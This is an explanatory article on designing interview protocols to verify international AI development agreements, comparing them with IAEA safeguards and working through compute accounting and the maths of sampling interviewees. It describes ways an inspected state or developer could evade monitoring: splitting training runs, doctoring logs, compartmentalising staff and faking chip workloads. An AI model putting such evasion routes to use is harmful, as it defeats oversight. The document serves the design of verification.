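# Designing interview protocols for verifying AI development agreements

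## What interviews could verify in an AI agreement

An AI development agreement would commit states to limit how they, or the companies on their territory, build and use advanced artificial intelligence, or at least to let others check how they do it. The inspected state or developer would declare its chips, its training runs and its other uses of computing power. Inspectors would compare that declaration with physical measurements, computer records and the answers of the people who did the work. An interview protocol sets out who answers, on what terms, which questions they are asked, and what inspectors do when an answer and a record disagree. No such agreement or inspectorate is known to exist, so everything written about interviewing AI staff for this purpose is a proposal, some of it modelled on the practice of nuclear inspectors.

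Governments had not come close to such an agreement by early December 2026. Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced further rounds, the next due by November, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notification of incidents but no comprehensive governance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*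 reports that Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement includes this understanding. The nearest thing to outside inspection is a domestic commitment that six American companies made to the White House on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). None of these announcements caps training runs or allows inspections by another state.

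### How developers build a frontier model, and what an agreement might limit

Developers build frontier models, those near the limit of current capability, in overlapping stages. First, in pre-training, thousands of chips run one computation for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts text well. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further computation adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Staff evaluate the model during and after training, testing what it can do and what harm it could cause. In deployment, the finished model answers users' requests. Running the model this way is called inference. Here, a training run is any computation that produces a model or trains it further, including pre-training and reinforcement learning.

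The simplest rule would cap the size of a training run. Size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 1e25 FLOP, or a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The drafters of a cap would have to decide which operations count as training. Reinforcement learning, for instance, uses a lot of inference to generate the model's attempts, and a developer could argue that this inference is not training.

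Wasil and colleagues also consider licensing, under which certain kinds of run would need permission before they began. An agreement could instead require evaluations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security, and a halt to the further development or large-scale deployment of any model whose risks are unmanageable. The paper is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not been peer reviewed.

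Other rules would limit AI research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log every workload's size, user, type and model. Because such a rule limits computation rather than the number of researchers, it could cover work by AI agents as well as people. Compliance also depends on what the computation is for, and the same chips running much the same code may be used for a safety experiment one day and a capabilities experiment the next.

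A more drastic proposal would stop, for perhaps ten years, production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips built for inference. Two of its proponents, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Under that rule, the people worth questioning would mainly be those who design and manufacture chips.

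Inspectors need a rule to be stated as a claim that they can find true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats translating governance goals into such claims as a separate task. For example, an interviewer can ask specific questions to check the claim that "no training run exceeded 1e25 FLOP between January and March", but "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check.

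### An example declaration

Suppose an agreement sets that cap of 1e25 FLOP per run. A developer declares a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 AI chips and reports on a 90-day period. It declares one large training run of 8e24 FLOP, which used 8,192 of the chips for 28 days.

Chip-hours and utilisation make the declaration checkable. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the model's own calculations use; the rest is lost to delays such as waiting for data or for other chips. The example assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%.

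| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 16,384 chips × 90 days × 24 hours | 35.4 million |
| Chip-hours of the declared run | 8,192 chips × 28 days × 24 hours | 5.5 million |
| Size of the declared run | 5.5 million × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 | 7.9e24 FLOP, declared as 8e24 |
| Chip-hours left over | 35.4 million − 5.5 million | 29.9 million |
| FLOP possible in the hours left over | 29.9 million × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 | 4.3e25 FLOP |

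The declared figures agree with each other, and the run is about a fifth below the cap of 1e25 FLOP. But the same chips would have exceeded the cap if utilisation had been 51% instead of 40% over the same 28 days, or if the run had lasted eight more days at the declared pace. The conclusion that the run was legal therefore depends on the utilisation figure and the end date, both of which the inspected party supplied.

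The run also accounts for only about 16% of the available chip-hours. The other 29.9 million could have gone to small experiments, serving users, idle time or four more runs at the cap. A full declaration would have to cover those hours too.

These numbers are illustrative and small by 2026 standards. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The arithmetic is the same at that scale, but the same percentage error hides a much larger run.

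### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres have no large undeclared use, and that no large data centre is hidden. If all four conditions are met, every large-scale use of AI chips, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over several months, complies with the rules. They judge that interviews are one of six methods that could in principle serve all four tasks. The other five rely on security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence agencies.

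Inspectors could check the accuracy of declared runs by repeating random segments of the training on chips they trust and comparing the results. A match supports the claim that the computation took place, but it is much weaker evidence of how that computation fits into a larger project. Suppose the developer in the example made two runs of 8e24 FLOP, each under the cap, and started the second from the first run's final weights. Training the resulting model would have taken 1.6e25 FLOP in total, but chip logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips and when, could show two lawful jobs. The engineer who launched the second job knows which weights it started from and probably knows why the team split the work. An honest declaration would also include the starting weights, so her answers matter mainly when the declaration omits something.

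Inspectors could check evaluation results by running their own tests on a declared model, which Baker and colleagues suggest doing on separate, secured chips. But a low score on a dangerous capability may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard. The people who ran the original evaluation know whether they tested the strongest version, how hard they tried to elicit the capability, and which results they left out of the summary. European regulators already depend on what providers tell them. A civil-society letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) objects that the most demanding duties under EU law rest on providers' self-declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

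The search for undeclared use at known sites begins with compute accounting, which checks that declared uses add up to all the chip-hours available. Instruments do most of this checking. A power meter can show that racks were busy during a week when the developer declared them idle, but not what they were running. If the developer in the example labels five million chip-hours "safety research", the power readings look much as they would for any other heavy workload. The researchers who asked for those hours can describe the question they were working on and what became of the results. A manager can describe plans, including a run that has not started and so appears in no log. Dean and Larsen concede that simple company logging would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Staff may know about such cheating, because someone has to alter the logs, relabel the jobs or bypass the sensor.

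Inspectors can install meters only at data centres they know about. To find hidden ones, they would look to satellite images and records of where chips went after manufacture. Interviews could help, because staff at declared sites might know of colleagues who moved to an unnamed project, or of a copy of the weights that went to an unfamiliar address. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre under water to escape satellites. It might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such construction, so more people would know about the site. Interviews are limited here because the people who know most work at the hidden site, and the inspected party won't include them on any list it provides.

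That weakness matters more than an average across the tasks would suggest. As Baker and colleagues point out, a violator needs to defeat only one of the four and will choose the one with the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at three tasks and a 20% chance at the fourth (invented figures), their chance of catching a careful violator would be about 20%. As an exception, the paper notes that small violations spread across several tasks could add up to a large one. Interviews also become less useful as the forbidden activity shrinks, because a small deployment of an existing model needs few people. Baker and colleagues doubt that any method based on personnel would work well for such deployments.

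### Interviews and whistleblowing

Interviews and whistleblowing both rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people, and both may involve the same employee talking to the same inspector. A whistleblower knows about a violation and chooses to report it, whereas an interview, as Baker and colleagues use the term, may reveal a violation that the speaker meant to conceal or did not recognise as one.

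An engineer on the declared run in the example might complain that her job sat in a queue for a week because the other 8,192 chips were in use. If the developer declared those chips idle that week, she has exposed a discrepancy without accusing anyone, and she may not even have read the declaration. Her colleague might give a different reason for the delay. Neither remark would prove a violation, since people misremember dates and a broken network switch can also cause queues, but inspectors could use each one to decide which records to check.

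Whistleblowing and interviews also fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. Interviews could expose a violation through a loyal employee who lies badly, and a safe way to report could expose one through a disgruntled employee who lies well. Using both is therefore reasonable, though nobody has measured how often either would succeed against an AI developer, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of each unclear. They say better lie detection would make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because it could be abused.

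A violator's best defence against either method is compartmentalisation, limiting each employee's knowledge to what the job needs. If only a small, vetted and closely watched group understands the purpose of a run, most interviewees can answer truthfully and reveal nothing. But compartmentalisation disrupts the work, because the engineers who keep a large run going normally talk to one another constantly. Staff may also notice the restrictions even if they don't know what is being hidden.

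Interviews can also give willing informants a chance to talk. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting inspectors, so that rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would achieve little. They suggest regular in-person contact, for instance through semi-structured interviews, in which the inspector prepares the topics but can follow up on the answers. If inspectors meet privately with many employees on a fixed schedule, a meeting doesn't single anyone out as an informant, and employees who would be afraid to request one still get to speak with an inspector.

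## The proposals to interview AI staff and the nuclear practice behind them

Three 2024 papers with Akash Wasil of Georgetown University as lead author recommend interviewing AI staff. *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* is about the interview method itself, and later proposals cite it as prior work. Of the other two, one recommends interviews within the United States and the other recommends them under a treaty.

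Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wanted the US government to learn early of dangers inside American companies. In one of their scenarios, a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Some employees expect their managers to let the model do research on its own and fear the consequences for national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper's first recommendation is therefore for an agency, such as the cybersecurity agency CISA, to regularly interview employees of frontier developers. The paper also recommends placing auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors in nuclear safety, and notes that nuclear security and aviation already use similar interviews.

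In the domestic proposal, the government that interviews employees can also protect them. Under an international agreement, employees may lack that protection, because their own government may be the violator and the inspectors leave after the visit.

In their paper on treaty verification, Wasil and colleagues include interviews in inspections of AI developers, which would need the inspected state's permission. Inspectors would check that the developer runs authorised code and carries out evaluations and safeguards properly. They would also assess its safety culture and interview key personnel to draw out concerns about security. These open questions would let staff raise any worry, including ones the inspectors hadn't thought of. Wasil and colleagues warn that an inspection could fail if staff quickly change or hide software, if inspectors lack the specialised knowledge to follow what they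 see, or if a violator moves the forbidden work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. They think the expertise for these inspections exists, but somebody still has to decide which standards the inspectors would apply.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for a well-resourced state that tries to cheat. They propose that international inspectors interview the people who work on AI development, in neutral settings and with guarantees of their safety. They rate this as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. They allow one to four years for an AI system that could review sensitive data and release only a harmless verdict, and three to fifteen years for mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within safety limits. These are rough estimates of how soon states could use each method, not of how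 many violations it would catch.

Scher and Thiergart also value interviews for their flexibility. Technical methods can often check only narrow claims about a model, whereas an interviewer could ask whether a developer keeps a loosely worded safety commitment. Suppose a developer has promised to pause training if its tests reveal a serious risk. Logs can show that training continued after a worrying test, but only the people who discussed the result know whether anyone called the risk serious. But because the commitment is loosely worded, an honest manager and a dishonest one can both say they judged the risk not to be serious.

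Baker and colleagues worry that interviews could reveal sensitive information, and suggest limiting inspectors' questions to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on. This protects secrets, but a violator would also know what to prepare for. If the agreed scope covers only the size of individual runs, engineers who split one model's training into two lawful runs, as in the earlier example, can answer every question truthfully. An open question about what they found odd in the past quarter might reveal that the second run started from the first run's weights, but it might also reveal how the developer mixes its training data, which the inspectors don't need to know.

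Semi-structured interviews would be a compromise if the parties agreed on the topics in advance. The agreement would then need to specify who decides whether a follow-up question is on topic. If the inspected party decides, it could reject follow-up questions and limit the interview to the agreed list.

Another choice is the nationality of the interviewer. Baker and colleagues expect an inspected state to trust a third party more than a rival, which may be looking for secrets to steal. But an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. This would ease the inspected state's fear of spying only if that state believed the interviewers did not pass everything on to their employer.

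Baker and colleagues also expect personnel methods to protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to defeat security features in chips would need people to find a weakness, tamper with the hardware or alter the design at the factory. Yet their selected list of research problems covers the chip-based and sensor-based layers and omits interviews, so it offers little guidance to anyone who wants to fund work on better interviews. They attribute the omission to their selection criteria and to the unclassified nature of the research.

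Most of these proposals come from American and British institutions, but the paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, has Chinese and Western authors. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Interviews would fit most naturally under oversight. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

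### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Wasil and colleagues call the on-site inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the closest precedent for inspections of AI developers. Through a system known as safeguards, the agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's safeguards tools and asked what each might look like for AI.

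The agency works with three streams of information. States supply the first, either voluntarily or because an agreement requires it. The agency collects the second itself, mostly during inspections. The third is all other relevant information, including news reports, the agency's own databases and what states report about each other. Analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec attributes the system's success to this comparison, because a false statement in one stream has to be consistent with the other two to go undetected.

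Much of the comparison concerns quantities. A facility sends the agency a list of its nuclear material, with the type, amount, location and form of each item and any changes since the last report. The agency then calculates a material balance, which compares what should be there with what inspectors find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg, but inspectors measure 512 kg, so 8 kg are unaccounted for.

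At this point, inspectors could use an explanation from staff to decide what to measure. The plant manager might say that the missing uranium was left in the pipes after a process change in March. Inspectors could ask the technicians separately when the change took place, read the maintenance records and measure the uranium in the pipes. Finding about 8 kg would confirm the explanation, while finding 1 kg would show that it was wrong or incomplete, even if the manager had given it sincerely.

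Under Krawec's definitions, the manager's written explanation would fall in the first stream and a technician's on-site reply to an inspector in the second, because the agency collected the reply. But the technician works for the plant, and her employer may have told her what to say. Treating her reply as independent evidence would count the state's version twice. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with engineers whom a company's lawyers have prepared, and should give less weight to their answers matching the declaration than to their answers matching a meter reading.

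Inspectors also need to know what happened between visits. The agency's seals for nuclear material each carry a unique identifier, so inspectors can tell on their next visit whether someone has opened a container. Its cameras are designed to show whether someone has tampered with them. Its staff also inspect facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest similar cameras and design checks for AI data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. They class both as supplements because neither can complete any of the four verification tasks alone.

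Krawec thinks the most promising tool for early use is the agency's database of public information. Software searches the web for keywords and adds news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day on this. A version for AI could hold model releases, research papers, patent filings and data on chip shipments. Researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer, so Krawec rates its feasibility as high.

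Such a database would also help interviewers. If a developer's engineer gives a conference talk about an experiment on 4,000 chips, and the declaration lists no experiment of that size, the inspector can ask about the discrepancy without revealing a secret source. The engineer may have a good answer, for instance that the experiment ran before the period the declaration covers.

Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States already tell the agency more than they must, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, and some report more often than once a year. AI developers could similarly publish misuse incidents, results of attempts to break their safeguards, and their participation in outside audits. She gives the lowest rating of the three to a hardware inventory, the AI counterpart of the itemised list of nuclear material, because it requires a central body with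 the power to demand it. However, her ratings mostly reflect what could happen soon and without a treaty. An agreement that established an inspectorate would supply that power, and the inventory would be one of the first things for the inspectorate to request.

The agency's powers come from several types of agreement, including comprehensive safeguards agreements and additional protocols, and a state's reporting duties depend on which of these it has in force. An AI inspectorate would likewise have only the rights its founding text gave it. Wasil and colleagues call the agency's inspections as a whole the closest precedent, but they cite no clause that entitles nuclear inspectors to question staff. Drafters who wanted interviews would therefore be wise to write out that right in full.

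Requiring developers in the agreement's text to make staff available would also make a refusal count against them. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's refusal to cooperate can count as a sign that it has broken the underlying rule, and that an AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation of procedure. Without that requirement, a developer that keeps its engineers away from inspectors has broken no rule.

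Chemical and strategic arms control offer other practices to copy. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons begin a visit to a chemical plant with a tour, then draw up a detailed plan, inspect the site and review its records. They inspect more intensively when the chemicals are more dangerous. The organisation also allows challenge inspections at short notice on suspicion of cheating. Short notice for interviews would give staff less time to rehearse. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, mainly to count warheads and weapons on bombers and to confirm that the other side had converted or dismantled weapon systems. The treaty is a good model for counting chips but less useful for questioning researchers, because its inspectors were checking physical objects.

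The IAEA's record is also a reason for caution. Baker and colleagues point out that it has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Wasil and colleagues add that intelligence is hard to use as evidence in an international forum because the source is often classified. Interviews might help inspectors find evidence they can cite openly. For example, an inspector who has heard privately of an undeclared cluster could ask staff about recent deliveries of cooling equipment, then look for the invoices. But if her questions are too specific, they will reveal that someone informed her.

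### Chips, electricity and code compared with uranium

Wasil and colleagues note that AI inspections would focus more on software and computing resources than on physical material. This changes what an interview can do. In the uranium example, inspectors could test the manager's story because the uranium was still somewhere in the plant, but they can count only some of what AI development leaves behind.

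| | Can inspectors measure it? | Can they measure it again months later? | Does it show how staff used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Yes, by weighing and sampling | Yes, if it is still there | Partly: a sample shows how far someone enriched it |
| AI chips | Yes, by counting and checking identifiers | Yes, if they are still there | No |
| Chip-hours | Only with logs or meters running at the time | No, only the records remain | Partly, if the logs are honest |
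| Weights, code and data | Only the copies that staff show them | Yes, but staff may have changed or copied them | Partly |

Chips are the closest counterpart to nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors could start immediately if they had physical access. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

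Electricity is the other physical quantity. Wasil and colleagues believe that inspectors could estimate a data centre's FLOP from the energy entering it, but they call the method unproven in practice and suspect that coarse readings would reveal only large violations.

Counting chips does not show what they were used for. Nuclear material keeps some physical trace of its history, since weapons-grade uranium differs from reactor fuel. But a chip used for a forbidden run in March looks the same in April as one used to answer users' questions. Inspectors have to reconstruct how its chip-hours were used after those hours have passed.

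Suppose that inspectors arrive in April at the 16,384-chip cluster from the earlier example, and the declaration says that half the chips stood idle for one week in January. Those chips could have supplied about 1.4 million chip-hours that week, enough at 40% utilisation for 2e24 FLOP, a fifth of the 1e25 cap. If no trusted meter was running in January, inspectors cannot measure what the chips did. A manager says that a network fault stopped the work. Inspectors can ask for the repair ticket, question the technician who fixed the fault and look for messages from the users whose jobs stopped, but all of this evidence comes from the inspected party. Nuclear inspectors can disprove a false story about uranium in the pipes by measuring the pipes, but a false story about January might pass every check available in April.

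Inspectors would then rely most on interviews where they have the least evidence to check them against. Meters should therefore be installed and logs secured before the period that the agreement covers, so that inspectors can check any explanation of a gap against independent evidence. Without that evidence, they can still compare several people's accounts, but those accounts may agree only because the interviewees were well prepared.

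Files are even harder to track, because copying a model's weights doesn't reduce what the declared data centre holds, whereas shipping uranium reduces a plant's stock. If an engineer says that her team deleted its experimental version of a model, inspectors can check the disk she shows them but not every disk she might have used. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside the data centre where the model was trained, under security strong enough to resist insiders working for the state that runs it. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to rely largely on the word of the people who say they deleted the weights and of colleagues who might contradict them.

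The amount of computing power that matters also changes. Baker and colleagues note that a given AI capability requires less computing power over time, while the total available grows. An accounting error too small to hide a dangerous run in the agreement's first year could hide one a few years later, so interviews would have to detect smaller projects as the years passed.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

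Inspectors can't weigh code, but they could ask to read it, along with everything that staff write about it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this Whole-Lab Inspection and presents it as a way for the United States and China to slow AI development without new technology. It argues that human inspectors with enough access could do the monitoring while better devices for monitoring chips are still in development. This is a reply to sceptics of a slowdown, who argue that current devices are not yet robust and that a determined state could fake workloads by extracting a chip's secret keys or by using lasers to flip bits in its memory.

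American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use, which AI Frontiers compares to the access of a company's chief of information security. AI agents, either the company's own or ones the inspectors trust, could search these records for possible violations. Inspectors would also sit alongside staff and question them about their work.

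Under these conditions, inspectors could ask about what they had just seen instead of working through an agreed list of questions in a neutral room. An inspector might read an engineer's message asking a colleague to restart training from last month's weights, check which job started an hour later, and walk over to ask the engineer why. The engineer would have little time to rehearse, and the next message in the thread might contradict the answer. But an employee who wanted to report something would have to do so at her desk in front of her colleagues, unless inspectors also offered the confidential meetings described in the earlier proposals.

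This access is meant to support rules that can't be checked by counting chips. One rule would restrict AI systems that independently develop their successors. Inspectors would look at the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether they serve capabilities research, and they could limit how long agents work without supervision. Another rule would limit post-training, the training that follows pre-training, to approved areas such as safety or medicine. Staff explanations matter a great deal for this rule because the same dataset of programming problems could be used in a permitted project to write verified code or a forbidden attempt to improve the model's general ability.

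AI Frontiers suggests that detecting forbidden runs this way might be "largely trivial", because companies already save logs of their experiments and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes. In nuclear arms control, the comparison case, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors could count physical objects, whereas an AI company writes its own work logs and could falsify them. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to evade data centre inspections. A cheating state could also do the forbidden work on separate computers that feed none of the systems open to inspectors. Full access to the official records would make this harder, because staff would have to keep two sets of work habits and never mix them up. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of detection on a company that was trying to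 cheat, so the claim that it would be easy is a guess.

Trade secrets are the most serious obstacle. Inspectors from a rival state would see unreleased algorithms, training methods and security arrangements, and a country in the lead would have more to lose than one behind. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of this. Employees change companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and governments can bribe or coerce insiders or break in through software and the hardware supply chain. If a country raced ahead in secret, its rival would therefore soon catch up.

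The reply shows that secrets already leak, but not that opening the files would do little further harm. Theft takes effort, yields fragments and may cause a diplomatic crisis if discovered, whereas an inspector would have lawful access to everything and could learn from a hundred failed experiments which approaches to avoid. AI Frontiers' example of insiders, Chinese nationals at American companies, also concerns leaks in only one direction, and China would have to accept the exposure of its own companies too. A better argument for accepting the loss is that a stolen method is less useful during a slowdown, because the rival may not run the large training job that would exploit it. If the agreement collapsed, however, each side would keep what it had learned, and the side with more chips could use it faster.

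Some of the loss might be avoidable. Baker and colleagues point out that operators could wipe an AI auditor's memory of what it had read, which they cannot do with a human inspector. Scher and Thiergart note that such an auditor would have to be capable and trustworthy. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, which would remove one good reason for refusing to let inspectors in but would not protect commercial secrets.

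The other main objection is that Whole-Lab Inspection covers only the labs that inspectors know about. AI Frontiers answers that chip production is so concentrated that auditors could use manufacturers' production and sales records to work out how many chips exist. They would compare that total with the number of chips at declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

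Whether this works depends on how many chips a violator needs. Scher and Thiergart warn that several collections of perhaps 5,000 chips could combine for a large run, so monitoring may have to extend to relatively small data centres. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier example, 5,000 chips would reach 1e25 FLOP in about 58 days, or 116 days if scattering them halved their utilisation. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. To catch 5,000 missing chips, auditors would need to notice the loss of one in every 300 to 400 of that year's H100s. Ordinary breakages, resales and clerical errors could hide a gap of that size.

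AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could still slow its rival through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. This threat may make states less willing to grant the access that the proposal needs, because an inspector who has spent a year inside a data centre knows which equipment is hardest to replace and where the site's defences are weak.

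The proposal also stations most of its inspectors in the wrong place to find missing chips. Chips that never reach a declared lab go missing somewhere between the factory and the data centre, and the sales staff, freight agents and resellers along that route do not work at the companies under inspection.

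## Whom to interview and on what terms

To choose interviewees, inspectors have to start from the violation and ask who would know of it. A list drawn up at an AI developer's office would leave out the freight agents and resellers who could expose missing chips, because they do not work for the developer. Baker and colleagues do this for three kinds of violation. The table condenses their lists and adds an invented example of what one of those people might know.

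| Violation | Who would have information | What one of them might know |
|---|---|---|
| A false declaration about a declared run, model or test | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials and executives who ordered or coordinated the violation; specialists who deceived the monitoring equipment | The second run started from the first run's weights |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the undeclared work, or on lawful work altered to hide it; officials and executives; specialists who deceived the equipment; cluster managers | The chips were busy in a week when the developer declared them idle |
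| An undeclared cluster | Everyone named in the rows above; people who design, build, maintain and guard data centres; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff | The company paid for cooling equipment that no declared site received |

Researchers, cluster managers and accountants each know different things about a project. A researcher can explain what a run was for but may not know how many chips it used. A cluster manager knows which team had which chips but perhaps only the code name of the team's project. An accountant may know neither, but she can remember paying a cooling firm that does no work at any declared site. Inspectors who questioned only researchers would miss some of the answers about payments and chip allocations, which are among the easiest to check because they leave records.

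Officials who ordered a violation know the most about it and have the strongest reasons to lie. Questioning them is still worthwhile, because an official who has personally confirmed a declaration will find it harder to blame a clerk if the declaration turns out to be false.

Few hardware security researchers have the skill to defeat a chip's security features. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good offensive work of this kind and that they all know each other. The same academic put the American total at 100 to 200, counting graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report. But these numbers are two people's estimates, and a government's own specialists may not publish or attend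 conferences.

### How many people there are to question

Baker and colleagues measure the size of a frontier project by counting the people developers credited in their papers. They found 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 listed as core), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 (222 core) and 1,254 for Google's Gemini (712 core). These counts are only a rough guide to project size, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the developers defined "contributor" differently. A project in 2026 may have more staff, or fewer if AI agents have taken over much of the engineering.

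The lists also leave out people inspectors would want to meet, probably including data centre maintenance staff, employees of suppliers and some of the developer's own product staff. The GPT-4 count excludes Microsoft, although OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure. If an agreement opened only the developer's offices to inspectors, they could therefore miss the people who ran the chips.

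Some companies in the supply chain have far too many employees to interview them all. The chip manufacturer TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting visits mainly to the most relevant staff. The inspected party would usually say who is relevant, and it could leave people out or send impostors. Inspectors could compare its list with publications and social media, but this works best for staff with a public career, because people on a secret project may have stopped publishing years ago. Inspectors could also test whether each person has the knowledge that the job requires, and an impostor might confess. Finally, they could ask whether the number of people in a role is normal. If a developer listed only three engineers for a cluster of 16,384 chips, for example, inspectors should ask who covers the night shifts.

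### Random and targeted selection

Inspectors could choose people at random from the staff list, or select them because of their role or something in the records. Random selection prevents the inspected party from knowing whom to coach and casts no suspicion on the employees chosen. Targeted selection uses what inspectors already know, but it may reveal what they suspect and who told them.

Random selection also allows inspectors to calculate their chance of meeting someone who knows. Suppose there are N relevant staff, K of them know about a violation, and inspectors draw n names. The chance that the sample includes at least one person who knows is

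1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only people who don't know.

If 20 people know about a violation in a project of 300, about the size of GPT-4's contributor list, and inspectors interview 30 people at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 89%. But if each person who knows has only a 10% chance of revealing anything in an interview, whether on purpose or by mistake, the chance that inspectors learn something falls to about 18%.

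Now suppose that the developer has confined the knowledge to five people. The chance of including one of them is

1 − (270 × 269 × 268 × 267 × 266) / (300 × 299 × 298 × 297 × 296) ≈ 0.41

and the chance that anyone reveals anything is about 0.05. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing interviewees, with the same assumed 10%.

| Whom inspectors interview | 20 people know: sample includes one | 20 people know: someone reveals something | 5 people know: sample includes one | 5 people know: someone reveals something |
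|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random from all 300 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 30 at random from a group of 60 that includes everyone who knows | above 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| All 300 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.41 |

Lack of candour limits these results more than sampling does. If each person who knows of a violation has a 10% chance of revealing it and only five people know, inspectors who interviewed every employee would still miss it more than half the time. If better conditions raised that chance to 50%, 30 random interviews would succeed about 65% of the time against the violation that 20 people know about. Private rooms and protection from reprisal could therefore help as much as conducting several times as many interviews.

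Compartmentalisation helps the violator. Cutting the number of people who know about the violation from 20 to five reduces the chance of detection from 0.18 to 0.05. The five who remain are also likely to be the most loyal, so their chance of revealing anything may be well below 10%.

The calculation also assumes that each person's candour is independent of the others', which raises the inspectors' estimated chance of success. If one lawyer has coached all 20 people, they may all keep to the coached account or all depart from it. In the extreme case, the coaching has a 10% chance of failing for everyone and otherwise works on everyone, so the chance of success is 0.89 × 0.1, or about 0.09. Nobody has measured the 10% figure for AI staff, so these results are useful for comparing ways to choose interviewees but not for predicting how many violators inspectors would catch.

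The gain from targeting in the table depends on choosing the right 60 people. If everyone who knows about the violation works in another department, the chance of interviewing one of them is zero. A sensible compromise is to draw names at random within each group of staff in Baker and colleagues' lists, taking more from the groups closest to the suspected violation. Inspectors would draw the names themselves at short notice, and would always interview the people in a few particular posts, such as the head of the team that allocates chips.

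### The conditions of the interview

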